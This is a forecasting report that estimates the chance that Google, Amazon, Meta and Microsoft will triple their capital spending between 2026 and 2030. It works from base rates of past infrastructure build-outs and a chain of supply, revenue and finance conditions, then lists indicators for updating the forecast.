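In early 2023 there were good reasons to expect a plateau. Capex was flat, cloud customers were cutting their bills, and ChatGPT was a few months old with little revenue. Even ignoring the pause and extending the 28 per cent yearly growth of 2020 to 2022 would have produced a forecast of about $430 billion for 2026, some $300 billion less than the midpoint of the four companies' guidance. The first strong public evidence against a plateau came in May 2023, when Nvidia forecast $11 billion of revenue for the next quarter, compared with the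 roughly $7 billion analysts had expected.

Growth resumed after all three pauses, but they happened when the industry was far smaller. A 31 per cent fall in Nvidia's revenue was about $1 billion in 2018 and would be about $36 billion now. None of the pauses would have met the companion question's threshold of a 25 per cent fall in yearly capex.

### Choosing cases before looking at the results

A build-out enters the comparison if it meets three conditions:

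- Private companies paid for most of it, and it created long-lived physical capacity.
- At some point its yearly spending or volume was at least double the level of one of the three previous years.
- Yearly figures exist for at least a decade after that.

The hyperscalers' AI boom first met the doubling condition in 2025, and the working question starts from 2026, so each past case also starts from the year after its boom first met it. The comparison uses spending where a good data series exists and physical volume where it doesn't. It excludes the hyperscalers' own earlier spending because that is part of what the forecast is about.

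The British railway figures are the same ones used in the account of the 1840s boom. The other figures are rounded and come from Poor's railway manuals for American track, the trade body CTIA for mobile networks, the trade body USTelecom for all telecoms networks, the Global Wind Energy Council for wind, BloombergNEF for solar, Clarksons for ships and Baker Hughes for drilling rigs.

| Build-out and yearly measure | Starting year | Multiple four years later | Outcome | Fall of 25% or more within three years |
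|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, investment | 1846 | 0.4 | Contraction | Yes, 1849 |
| American railways, miles built | 1867 | 3.3 | Large expansion | No |
| American mobile networks, investment | 1990 | 2.8 | Moderate growth | No |
| Wind power worldwide, capacity installed | 2000 | 2.2 | Moderate growth | No |
| American telecoms networks, investment | 2000 | 0.5 | Contraction | Yes, 2002 |
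| Solar power worldwide, investment | 2008 | 2.4 | Moderate growth | No |
| Dry bulk ships, tonnage delivered | 2011 | 0.5 | Contraction | Yes, 2013 |
| American shale oil, drilling rigs in use | 2011 | 0.8 | Plateau | No |

The next table shows each build-out up to its first peak before a fall of about a fifth or more. Early investors are those who had invested by the starting year.

| Build-out | Peak | Later fall | Years to regain the peak | Did early investors profit? |
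|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | £44 million, 1847 | 77% by 1851 | more than 13 | Some, mainly on older lines |
| American railways | 7,400 miles, 1871 | 77% by 1875 | 10 | Some; many lines defaulted |
| American mobile networks | $14.5 billion, 1998 | 26% in 1999 | 2 | Yes |
| Wind power | 45 gigawatts, 2012 | 20% in 2013 | 2 | Some |
| American telecoms networks | $118 billion, 2000 | about 50% by 2003 | more than 20 | Mostly not |
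| Solar power | $155 billion, 2011 | 23% by 2013 | 4 | Manufacturers mostly not |
| Dry bulk ships | 100 million tonnes, 2012 | over 50% by 2014 | not yet regained | Mostly not |
| American shale oil | 1,530 rigs, 2014 | 73% by 2016 | not yet regained | Mostly not |

All eight build-outs eventually had a sizeable fall, but in five of them it came more than three years after the starting year. Early investors clearly did well only in mobile networks. The shale figures understate that industry's growth, because each rig became much more productive and oil output kept rising with fewer rigs.

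### Rough base rates and how far to trust them

Of the eight cases, one was a large expansion, three were moderate growth, one was a plateau and three were contractions. With so few cases, adding one imaginary case to each outcome before dividing is safer, as in the rule for zero counts. That gives 2/12, or 17 per cent, for a large expansion, 33 per cent for moderate growth, 17 per cent for a plateau and 33 per cent for a contraction. For the companion question, the same adjustment changes three falls in eight to 4/10, or 40 per cent.

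These numbers depend heavily on the starting year. The next table moves every case one year earlier or later and repeats the calculation.

| Starting year | Large expansions | Base rate | Falls of 25% or more | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 2 of 8 | 25% | 2 of 8 | 30% |
| As listed | 1 of 8 | 17% | 3 of 8 | 40% |
| One year later | none | 8% | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The first row suits a forecaster who thinks the AI boom is younger than these build-outs were, and the last suits one who thinks it is older. A reasonable range is therefore 8 to 25 per cent for the working question and 30 to 50 per cent for its companion. The cases are not fully independent, since the American telecoms total includes mobile networks, and wind and solar benefited from some of the same policies.

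Relying only on remembered cases can give opposite answers, depending on which cases are chosen. British railways, telecoms and dry bulk ships all had a fall of at least 25 per cent and no large expansion, while solar power and mobile phones had no such fall. Accounts of those two successes also usually give growth in gigawatts and subscribers instead of money. Kelly reports that mobile subscriptions worldwide grew by 48.8 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995, which is almost fivefold in four years, while American mobile companies' yearly investment grew less than threefold between 1990 and 1994. Solar installations rose more than fourfold from 2008 to 2012, but spending on them rose only 2.4-fold.

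The entry rule reduces this bias but does not remove it. Someone still has to think of an industry before checking whether it qualifies, and statisticians are more likely to have kept figures for industries that became important. Build-outs that doubled and then disappeared are probably missing, so the true rate of contraction may be somewhat higher than the rate in the table.

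## Combining the evidence into a probability forecast

The evidence supports roughly a 23 per cent chance that the four hyperscalers' capex in 2030 will be at least three times its 2026 level. Moderate growth is the most likely outcome, and the median forecast is $1.4 trillion. These figures come from an illustrative calculation that averages two estimates, one based on past build-outs and the other on what a threefold rise would need. Most of the inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

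### Starting from past build-outs

The base rates from the eight past build-outs take no account of what companies and analysts expect for 2027.

In August analysts expected the four companies to spend $934.5 billion in 2027, according to I/O Fund, an investment newsletter. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026) gives growth forecasts of 50 per cent from Goldman Sachs and about 25 per cent from the research firm Entext. Those rates would raise capex from $730 billion to between $0.9 trillion and $1.1 trillion. To reach triple the $730 billion by 2030, capex would then have to grow by 26 to 34 per cent a year for three more years.

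A forecaster adjusts the base rates by multiplying each one by the chance of seeing such strong guidance if that outcome were going to happen. The forecaster then divides each product by the sum of all four so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

| Outcome | Base rate | Chance of strong 2027 guidance | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large expansion | 17% | 90% | 0.150 | 26% |
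| Moderate growth | 33% | 70% | 0.233 | 40% |
| Plateau | 17% | 70% | 0.117 | 20% |
| Contraction | 33% | 25% | 0.083 | 14% |

The third column is a judgement. A plateau allows capex of up to $1.1 trillion in 2030, so a strong 2027 is about as consistent with a plateau as with moderate growth. A contraction would require capex to fall by about 45 per cent from $1 trillion, which is harder to reconcile with the guidance but has precedents. British railway investment rose by 46 per cent in 1847 and was 70 per cent lower three years later.

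The hyperscalers' own record looks more encouraging, but it is a poor base rate. By Vanguard's totals, their capex grew 2.5-fold from 2020 to 2024 and 3.2-fold from 2021 to 2025, and current guidance implies 4.6-fold growth from 2022 to 2026. The problem is that these periods overlap and all fall within the boom whose future is in question.

### What a threefold rise needs

Capex can reach $2.19 trillion only if suppliers can deliver the equipment and power, users pay enough to justify the purchases, and the companies can raise the money.

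**The estimated probability that supply will allow a threefold rise is 65 per cent.** Chipmakers' plans are roughly compatible with that rise, but the four companies would have to add about 29 gigawatts in 2030, compared with 13 in 2026. Banks disagree about whether that is realistic. JPMorgan expects the whole industry to build 151 gigawatts from 2027 to 2031, or 30 a year, so the four companies would need almost all of it. Morgan Stanley expects the capacity of five companies, the four hyperscalers and SpaceX, to rise from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120 in 2028, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (2026). That is also 30 a year, but for five companies alone and two years before 2030. Memory could limit supply sooner. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, which summarises a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, says buyers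 have reserved almost all the memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028. The estimate stays above half because the threshold is in dollars and scarcity raises prices.

**If supply permits, revenue has an estimated 40 per cent chance of growing enough.** Users' payments would have to grow by about 62 per cent a year to $2.1 trillion. Some cloud businesses are growing that fast. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Amazon's chief executive, quoted by Fitzgerald, thinks AWS can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which is fast for its size but below the required rate. ANI's *Cloud Revenue Expected to Outpace Capex Growth in 2027 Says HSBC Report* reports a more hopeful view, that hyperscalers' sales will grow faster than their capex in 2027. That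 is plausible for cloud sales, but the companies' total sales are very unlikely to grow by 25 to 50 per cent. Even after one good year, revenue would need three more years of fast growth.

**If supply and revenue are both sufficient, there is a 90 per cent chance that finance will be too.** JPMorgan thinks debt markets are approaching their limits, and that the industry will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, largely from the companies' own cash flow. If users were paying $2.1 trillion a year, the companies would have much of that cash.

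The chance that all three conditions hold is:

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.23

### Why the conditions are not independent

The second and third numbers assume that the earlier conditions already hold. A forecaster who ignored this would ask how likely each condition is on its own, and get lower numbers. Suppose users would be willing to pay enough in 25 per cent of the cases where supply falls short. The overall chance of sufficient revenue is then 35 per cent:

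0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.35

Suppose also that investors would provide the money in only 36 per cent of the cases where supply or revenue falls short. The overall chance of finance is then 50 per cent. Multiplying the three separate chances gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.50, or 11 per cent, about half the correct answer. The conditions tend to hold together because strong revenue reassures lenders and gives suppliers a reason to build factories and power plants. Conversely, according to Moody's, if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, borrowing will rise and higher financing costs could eventually slow spending.

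The order of the steps does not affect the result as long as the probabilities are consistent. Starting with revenue, there is a 35 per cent chance that users pay enough and, if they do, a 75 per cent chance that supply permits the build-out. Multiplying these gives 26 per cent, the same as 65 per cent times 40 per cent.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applied this method to a longer chain of events leading to AI that could transform the economy. It put the chance of a massive increase in chip and power production at 46 per cent if the earlier steps occurred, and noted that some steps might fit better in a different order. In a long chain, a small underestimate at every step makes the final product far too low.

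### Shocks outside the trend

The 23 per cent estimate applies only if politics, war and sudden technical changes do not intervene. The next table adds five such events. Each adjustment is the event's probability multiplied by the difference it would make to the chance of a large expansion.

| Event before the end of 2030 | Chance of event | Chance of large expansion if it happens | Adjustment (percentage points) |
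|---|---|---|---|
| Laws or AI labs sharply limit AI development | 10% | 5% | −1.8 |
| Conflict over Taiwan cuts off advanced chips | 7% | 0% | −1.6 |
| Much stricter export rules | 20% | 18% | −1.0 |
| Sudden efficiency gain that reduces demand for computing | 10% | 10% | −1.3 |
| Sudden gain in what AI can do | 10% | 45% | +2.2 |

Together they lower the estimate by 3.5 points, to 20 per cent.

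The Taiwan figure comes from the 2023 forecast, which gave a 70 per cent chance that war would not derail AI by 2043. If the risk is spread evenly over twenty years, the chance of derailment in any four-year period is 1 − 0.70^(4/20), or about 7 per cent. The forecast also gave a 70 per cent chance that regulation would not derail AI. The table uses 10 per cent here rather than 7 because labs could also slow down voluntarily, and a limit too weak to derail AI could still keep capex below the threshold. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion in 2027 is conditional on no serious "pacing" of the AI market. But a pause in training new models would not stop people from using existing ones, so some demand for computing would continue.

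Local opposition to data centres has had little effect on total capacity so far. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, notes that such opposition has led Amazon, Microsoft and Google to abandon multibillion-dollar projects. Yet forecasts of how much North American capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves had changed by only about 1 per cent.

Stricter export rules would hurt chipmakers and Asian data centres more than the four hyperscalers, which might even find chips easier to get. An efficiency gain is the hardest event to assess because cheaper AI can lead people to use much more of it. The efficiency row therefore covers only gains that outpace growth in use. UBS says it would reconsider its spending forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for computing.

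Adding the adjustments is too simple because it treats the events as independent of one another and of revenue. In the 2023 forecast, the odds of both war and regulation rise as AI approaches transformative abilities. If that is right, the worst shocks are most likely in the cases where revenue would have supported a large expansion, and 20 per cent is somewhat too high.

### The forecast for 2030

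Past build-outs give a probability of 26 per cent, and the chain of conditions gives 20 per cent. The historical estimate is higher partly because most of those build-outs were much smaller relative to the economy at the start of their four-year periods. The chain accounts for the size of the current build-out, but its three conditions may be too strict, since companies can overbuild for a year or two without enough revenue, as the railways did. Neither method is clearly better, so the forecast is the average of the two, 23 per cent.

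That leaves 77 per cent for the other outcomes. Dividing it in the proportions of the historical estimate would put moderate growth at 41 per cent, a plateau at 21 and a contraction at 15. The forecast lowers the contraction figure by five points, because the hyperscalers have long purchase commitments and large incomes from other businesses, and adds four of those points to the plateau.

| Outcome | Capex in 2030 ($ trillion) | Probability |
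|---|---|---|
| Large expansion | 2.19 or more | 23% |
| Moderate growth | 1.10–2.19 | 42% |
| Plateau | 0.55–1.10 | 25% |
| Contraction | below 0.55 | 10% |

The median is about $1.4 trillion, or 1.9 times the 2026 level. Since 35 per cent of the probability lies below $1.10 trillion, the median is a little over a third of the way through the moderate range on a logarithmic scale. The 80 per cent range runs from $0.55 trillion to about $3 trillion. The upper end is based on an assumed 3 per cent chance of a fivefold rise.

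If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, this median requires their spending to grow by 12 per cent a year after that. Most banks expect less growth. JPMorgan expects AI capex of $1.4 trillion in 2027 and a levelling-off in 2028. Its total of $7 trillion for 2027 to 2031 averages $1.4 trillion a year, which implies no overall growth. UBS forecasts a 7 per cent rise, from $1.4 trillion in 2027 to $1.5 trillion in 2028. Morgan Stanley is an exception, as its July figures imply 17 per cent growth in 2028.

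This report's forecast is higher than most of these because analysts have a record of raising their estimates. According to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*, they have raised their capex estimates for the 2027 financial year by an average of 183 per cent across five companies, compared with an average of 33 per cent over the past decade. The consensus for 2030 is about 1.5 times the 2026 level, or $1.1 trillion for the four companies. A typical revision of 33 per cent would raise that to about $1.5 trillion, close to the median here, while another revision of 183 per cent would raise it to $3.1 trillion, near the top of the range.

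### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. The total adjustment for shocks changes only in rows that concern it.

| Input | Central value | Values tried | Chance of large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, if supply permits | 40% | 20% to 60% | 17% to 29% |
| Base rate of large expansions | 17% | 8% to 25% | 17% to 28% |
| Supply | 65% | 45% to 85% | 19% to 26% |
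| Weight on past build-outs | half | none to all | 20% to 26% |
| Adverse shocks | as listed | twice as likely to none | 20% to 26% |
| Finance, if the rest holds | 90% | 75% to 100% | 21% to 24% |
| Strong guidance before a contraction | 25% | 40% to 15% | 22% to 24% |

Revenue affects the forecast most. Supply varies by the same 20 points in each direction but has less effect, because 20 points is half of revenue's 40% and less than a third of supply's 65%. The base rate matters almost as much as revenue, and it depends heavily on the choice of starting year. Finance has a small effect only because it enters the calculation after revenue.

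No single change in the table raises the probability of a large expansion above 50 per cent; a forecaster would have to be optimistic about several inputs at once. With supply at 85 per cent, revenue at 80 per cent and finance at 100 per cent, the chain gives 68 per cent before shocks, and the average with past build-outs is about 45 per cent.

### The chance of a sharp fall along the way

The companion question is whether there will be a fall of at least 25 per cent in 2027, 2028 or 2029. Past build-outs give a base rate of 40 per cent, but guidance makes a fall in 2027 very unlikely. If the risk were the same every year, ruling out 2027 would lower the estimate to 29 per cent. However, a strong first year is less reassuring than that calculation suggests, because the three past falls of this size all came in the second or third year.

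Current forecasts are more favourable. UBS thinks mergers among neoclouds and delays to some projects are more likely than a broad collapse, partly because neoclouds account for only about 8 per cent of its estimate of AI capex. Capital Economics, a research firm, is more pessimistic, but its scenario has AI investment falling by only about 10 per cent in 2028, according to China National Radio's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026).

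A reasonable estimate is 25 per cent. It should also fit the forecast for 2030, which a forecaster can check by estimating how often each outcome would include such a fall:

| Outcome in 2030 | Probability | Chance of a fall of 25% or more by 2029 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large expansion | 23% | 6% | 1% |
| Moderate growth | 42% | 15% | 6% |
| Plateau | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Contraction | 10% | 70% | 7% |

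The contributions add up to about 25 per cent. More than a quarter of that total comes from outcomes in which capex ends up at least 1.5 times its 2026 level.

### What platforms and panels expect

Few public forecasts address the same question, and the closest ones have quickly become outdated. In February 2026, Manifold's *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027*, a prediction market on the same four companies with very little trading, implied a 23 per cent chance that they would spend $800 billion or more in 2027. The companies now expect to spend nearly that much in 2026.

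In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, about data-centre capacity. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86. The experts' figure implies about 9 gigawatts of new capacity a year, less than the four hyperscalers appear to be adding in 2026. It is probably a better guide to what people knew in late 2025 than to capacity in 2030. The panel also underestimated progress on a hard programming test. Soon after the survey closed, a new model reached the score that the median expert had forecast for 2030.

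Forecasts of a crash depend heavily on their definitions. In August FutureSearch gave a 13 per cent chance of a significant pullback in AI capex by the end of 2026, but much of that came from the possibility that a strict reading of the rules would count cancelled projects as a pullback even if total spending rose. In late 2025 Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record, gave about a 30 per cent chance of an AI-driven fall of more than 20 per cent in AI-heavy shares within three years. In *AI is probably not a bubble*, he gave about a 55 per cent chance that OpenAI would renegotiate some deals while investment continued. Share prices usually fall more easily than construction, so his 30 per cent estimate suggests that 25 per cent for a sharp fall in capex may be slightly high, although the companion question covers an extra year.

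Market prices provide little evidence about 2030. According to Fortune (2026), the prediction market Kalshi publishes curves for the price of computing up to a year ahead, which suggest the price will stay fairly constant. The same article reports that Kalshi also has markets on capex at Google and Meta, but that trading in computing contracts is tiny compared with oil futures. Options on Nvidia's shares show how far investors think the share price might move, but they do not pay out on capex, and the share price can move for many other reasons.

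### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower Brier scores are better. Always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a newer version, the Brier Index, which converts the score to a scale where 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is what a coin-flipper would get.

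Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* gave a 75 per cent chance that capex at five hyperscalers would exceed $500 billion in 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, four of them had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is therefore (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. A 95 per cent forecast would have scored 0.0025.

For the working question, a forecast of 23 per cent will score 0.05 if the answer is no and 0.59 if it is yes. A forecast of 40 per cent would score 0.16 or 0.36. If the answer is no, the lower forecast will score better even if 40 per cent was the wiser estimate in 2026, so one result is not enough to tell skill from luck. Forecasters can learn more and learn it sooner by also giving probabilities for each year's capex, starting with whether the four companies spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

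## Choosing indicators that would confirm or refute the forecast

The 23 per cent estimate will start to change in January 2027, when TSMC publishes its investment plan and the hyperscalers begin to give theirs. The most useful indicator for 2030 is the growth of AI labs' revenue, because the forecast is more sensitive to revenue than to anything else. The hyperscalers' spending plans and the power they bring into use are the next most useful. Announcements, share prices and record chip sales get more attention but are less useful, because they would probably look much the same in 2027 whether capex later tripled or stopped growing.

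### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator takes different values under different outcomes, does so early, is hard for an interested company to manipulate, and is published on a regular schedule. Few indicators meet all four conditions. Rental prices, for example, are published daily, but sellers choose the prices they advertise. Waters reports that CoreWeave lists an H100 at $6.16 an hour on demand and at about $2.46 as spot capacity, which the owner can take back at short notice. An index of prices paid in completed rentals is harder to distort.

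Even an independent index's published values can change later. Silicon Data (2025), which distributes rental indices through Bloomberg and Refinitiv, recalibrated the past values of its A100 and H100 series when it improved its method. Forecasters should therefore save each reading when they take it.

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates two outcomes:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation under one outcome ÷ its probability under the other

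A forecaster multiplies the odds of the first outcome against the second by the observation's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation doesn't help tell the outcomes apart.

### A worked update on 2027 guidance

The starting forecast already assumes about $1 trillion. If the four companies' first guidance for 2027 totals at least $1.1 trillion, only the amount above that assumption should change the forecast.

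| Outcome in 2030 | Starting probability | Chance of guidance of $1.1 trillion or more | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large expansion | 23% | 45% | 0.104 | 35% |
| Moderate growth | 42% | 30% | 0.126 | 43% |
| Plateau | 25% | 20% | 0.050 | 17% |
| Contraction | 10% | 15% | 0.015 | 5% |

The figures in the third column are judgements, and the rest of the calculation works as it did for the base rates. The likelihood ratio between a large expansion and a plateau is 45 ÷ 20, or 2.25, which raises the odds of a large expansion against a plateau from 0.92 to 2.07.

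Weaker guidance would lower the forecast. Suppose that, if a large expansion is coming, guidance has a 48 per cent chance of falling between $0.9 trillion and $1.1 trillion and a 7 per cent chance of being lower. These figures should not be confused with the chance of a large expansion after such guidance, which would be 21 per cent for the middle range and 9 per cent for anything lower. The overall chances of the three ranges, from highest to lowest, are about 29, 53 and 18 per cent. Weighted by those chances, the three resulting forecasts average 23 per cent, the same as the forecast before the guidance. A forecaster who expects the next results to raise the estimate on average should therefore raise it now.

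Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several indicators can exaggerate the evidence. Suppose high hyperscaler guidance, a high TSMC budget and large Nvidia commitments are each twice as likely in a large expansion as otherwise. One of these would raise the probability of a large expansion from 23 to 37 per cent, and all three would raise it to 70 per cent if they were independent. But TSMC and Nvidia base their plans partly on what the hyperscalers tell them, so the correct probability is probably much closer to 37 per cent.

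### Twelve indicators and their thresholds

The ranking reflects how much each indicator should change a forecast for 2030. Readings between the columns fit moderate growth or provide little evidence either way.

| Rank | Indicator | Source and frequency | Looks ahead | Favours large expansion | Favours plateau | Favours contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue in a year | Company reports and press; roughly quarterly | 1–3 years | 100% or more | 40–60% | Under 30% |
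| 2 | Four hyperscalers' capex guidance for 2027 | Company results; quarterly | 1 year | $1.1 trillion or more | $730–900 billion | Under $730 billion |
| 3 | Gigawatts the four switch on in 2027 | Company results; quarterly but incomplete | 1–3 years | 16 or more | About 13 | Under 10 |
| 4 | TSMC's capex plan for 2027 | TSMC; January, with quarterly updates | 2–4 years | $82 billion or more | $60–64 billion | Under $52 billion |
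| 5 | Growth of hyperscalers' operating cash flow in a year | Company filings; quarterly | 1–2 years | 23% or more | About 10% | None |
| 6 | Yield on the best-rated data-centre bonds; share of a chip's price that lenders finance | Financial press; irregular | 6–18 months | 5% or less; 80% | About 7%; 50–60% | 8% or more; under 50% |
| 7 | H200 rental price, change over six months | Ornn; daily | 3–12 months | Flat or rising | Down 10–20% | Down over 30% |
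| 8 | Nvidia's supply commitments for fiscal 2029, as of October 2027 | Nvidia; quarterly | 15 months | $270 billion or more | About $200 billion | Under $150 billion |
| 9 | Backlog Microsoft expects to book within a year | Microsoft; quarterly | 1 year | $270 billion or more | About $200 billion | Under $150 billion |
| 10 | Late or cancelled capacity, as a share of planned capex | Company results; quarterly | 3–12 months | Delays under 10% | Delays over 10% for two quarters | Cancellations of 25% or more |
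| 11 | Customers' chip stocks, measured by the time from delivery to use | Nvidia; irregular | 3–9 months | About 1 month | About 2 months | 3 months or more |
| 12 | Days Nvidia waits for payment | Nvidia; quarterly | 3–6 months | Under 50 | 60–90 | Over 90 |

The revenue thresholds follow from the cost of the equipment. If the hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, the yearly charge on their AI equipment will rise by about 90 per cent, so the labs' revenue must roughly double to keep covering the same share. Sustaining capex at a plateau would require revenue growth of about 50 per cent a year. Growth of only 30 per cent would leave the industry with a large excess.

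Guidance of $1.1 trillion would lower the growth needed after 2027 from 32 to 26 per cent a year, while guidance of $900 billion would raise it. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as expecting capex to "increase significantly" in 2027 and Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more", but either phrase could describe growth of 20 or 60 per cent, so forecasters should wait for numbers.

For a large expansion, the four companies' yearly additions would have to grow by 22 per cent a year, reaching 16 gigawatts in 2027 and 29 gigawatts in 2030. The other two thresholds represent no growth and a fall of about a quarter. Forecasters should also compare the gigawatts companies switch on with those they announced. For example, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026), SpaceX plans to have 2.5–3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and to add about 10 more in 2027. If it added only four, that would be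 a good reason to discount similar promises heavily.

A threefold rise in capex needs yearly growth of 32 per cent, which would bring TSMC's budget to $82 billion. The analysts' average of $75 billion falls short of that, while Goldman Sachs and UBS estimate more. A budget under $52 billion would be below even TSMC's first plan for 2026 and would reverse the company's outlook, since Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC expects its spending to keep rising with demand. However, a low budget need not mean weak AI demand, because TSMC also makes chips for phones and computers. UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that TSMC is planning cautiously for 2027 because expensive components are hurting consumer markets.

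Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex as a share of operating cash flow* tracks this ratio quarterly for five companies, using their filings. The ratio rises when companies invest more or when their businesses earn less, so growth in cash flow is a better indicator. If cash flow grows 23 per cent a year, the four companies could probably borrow enough for a threefold rise in capex. If it grows 10 per cent a year, their cash flow in 2030 would almost cover capex of $1.1 trillion. If it doesn't grow, it would not cover their 2026 capex.

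The lending thresholds come from recent market terms. A Morgan Stanley strategist, cited by Infobae, said that issuing data-centre bonds becomes much harder when yields approach 8 per cent. Waters reports that lenders who financed 80 per cent of the price of chips in the summer now want to finance only 50 to 60 per cent.

A loan's interest rate can look healthy when its other terms are not. Asianet Newsable's *Nebius Says It Is ‘Sequencing’ Its Financing After Getting $3.5B From Citi* describes a loan at an initial 2.75 percentage points above the benchmark dollar rate, which is cheap for a neocloud, but Nebius must repay it within 364 days. The amount of lending also matters, because quoted yields are less informative when nobody is issuing bonds. CNA reports that investors had expected about $60 billion of riskier AI bonds in autumn 2026, but by mid-November a month had passed without a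 new deal.

For rental prices, the middle threshold is the decline expected from normal ageing. A two- or three-year-old chip that loses value evenly over six years loses about 12 to 17 per cent of its remaining value in six months. The lowest threshold has to exclude brief dips. *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026) reports that Ornn's B200 price fell by 31 per cent in three weeks, from $6.11 an hour on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June. By October, B200 rents were 120 per cent higher than in January, according to Ornn's data.

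One seller's prices are also a poor substitute for an index. SpaceX reduced its rates for small groups of Blackwell chips in late November, and Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that the company was offering 50,000 H200s at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below Ornn's price. Weak demand is one possible explanation. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) cites another from New Street Research, which thinks SpaceX was bringing small customers' rates closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid. CafeF also mentions surplus capacity in Asia after new export rules. A six-month fall across many sellers would be much stronger evidence of weak demand.

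Nvidia's total commitments are a poor indicator because they were already growing two- to threefold in most years before the latest jump. Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (2026) gives totals of $4.9 billion in January 2023, $16.1 billion in 2024, $30.8 billion in 2025 and $95.2 billion in 2026. The amount committed for the following fiscal year is more useful, if forecasters compare figures from the same month each year. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* listed $87 billion for fiscal 2028 at the end of July 2026. Three months later the figure was $203 billion, while the amount for fiscal 2029 had risen only from $88 billion to $92 billion. To keep pace with growth of 32 per cent a year, commitments for fiscal 2029 would need to reach about $270 billion by October 2027. Microsoft's threshold uses the same growth rate, starting from the roughly $200 billion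 of backlog it expected to book within a year.

The last three indicators change quickly but are useful for forecasting only a few months ahead. Late deliveries left Microsoft's capex about 10 per cent below plan in one quarter without any sign of weaker demand, so only larger or repeated delays should count. Cloud companies put Vera Rubin systems into use in about a month, half the time Tom's Hardware gives for the previous generation. If this began to take three months, it would suggest that chips were piling up or had no power.

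Payment times rank last because Nvidia can change them itself. Its customers took an average of 46 days to pay in fiscal 2020 to 2024, according to Barchart's *Why Is Everyone Worried About Nvidia’s Days Sales Outstanding?* The average rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July 2026, which Nvidia attributed to longer terms for certain customers with good credit ratings. Nvidia has since offered such customers between 90 days and a year to pay, Waters reports. An average above 90 days would mean generous terms had become normal and Nvidia was financing much of its own demand.

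### Why the most visible figures are weak evidence about 2030

Companies announce large projects in good times whether or not they later build them, and many agreements are conditional. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) notes that some of Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds can shrink or disappear if the neoclouds fail to raise the money or get the equipment running. Public statements can also conflict. Elon Musk said Anthropic wanted to rent much more computing from SpaceX, but ITHome reports that Anthropic executives had told analysts the agreement would not continue beyond mid-2027.

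Share prices respond to many things besides AI demand. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent in a day in October 2026, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that investors were worried about Alphabet's search business, where growth had slowed from 17 to 12 per cent. Share prices can also turn years before construction does, as they did with British railways.

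This quarter's chip sales mostly reflect earlier orders and how many chips suppliers can make. Suppose Nvidia has a 95 per cent chance of reporting another record quarter if a large expansion is coming, and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a record quarter raises the probability of a large expansion from 23 to 24 per cent. A sharp fall in sales would be much stronger evidence because it would be a surprise.

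### Two signals that can mislead

Chip rents can rise because users want more computing or because companies can't borrow to buy chips. A company that loses its loan has to rent instead, which adds to rental demand. Neoclouds that can't borrow also install fewer chips, which reduces the supply available to rent.

The second measurement to check is Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers. Strong demand and scarce credit both raise rents, but strong demand also raises these sales, while scarce credit reduces them. In the year to October 2026 these sales rose by 195 per cent and H200 rents also rose steeply, so demand is the better explanation for 2026. Libnanews calculates that these customers' share of data-centre sales fell from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent in the latest quarter. That change is too small to show a credit squeeze, especially as sales to them still grew by 18 per cent.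 If rents rose in 2027 while these sales fell, scarce credit would be the more likely cause, unless hyperscalers had taken more of a limited supply.

Falling capex is ambiguous because a company may have too few customers or too little power for its machines. The company's explanation is weak evidence, since managers would rather blame a supplier than admit to weak demand. Cloud revenue helps distinguish the two causes for a few months, but if a company cannot add capacity, its revenue will eventually stop growing even if customers want more.

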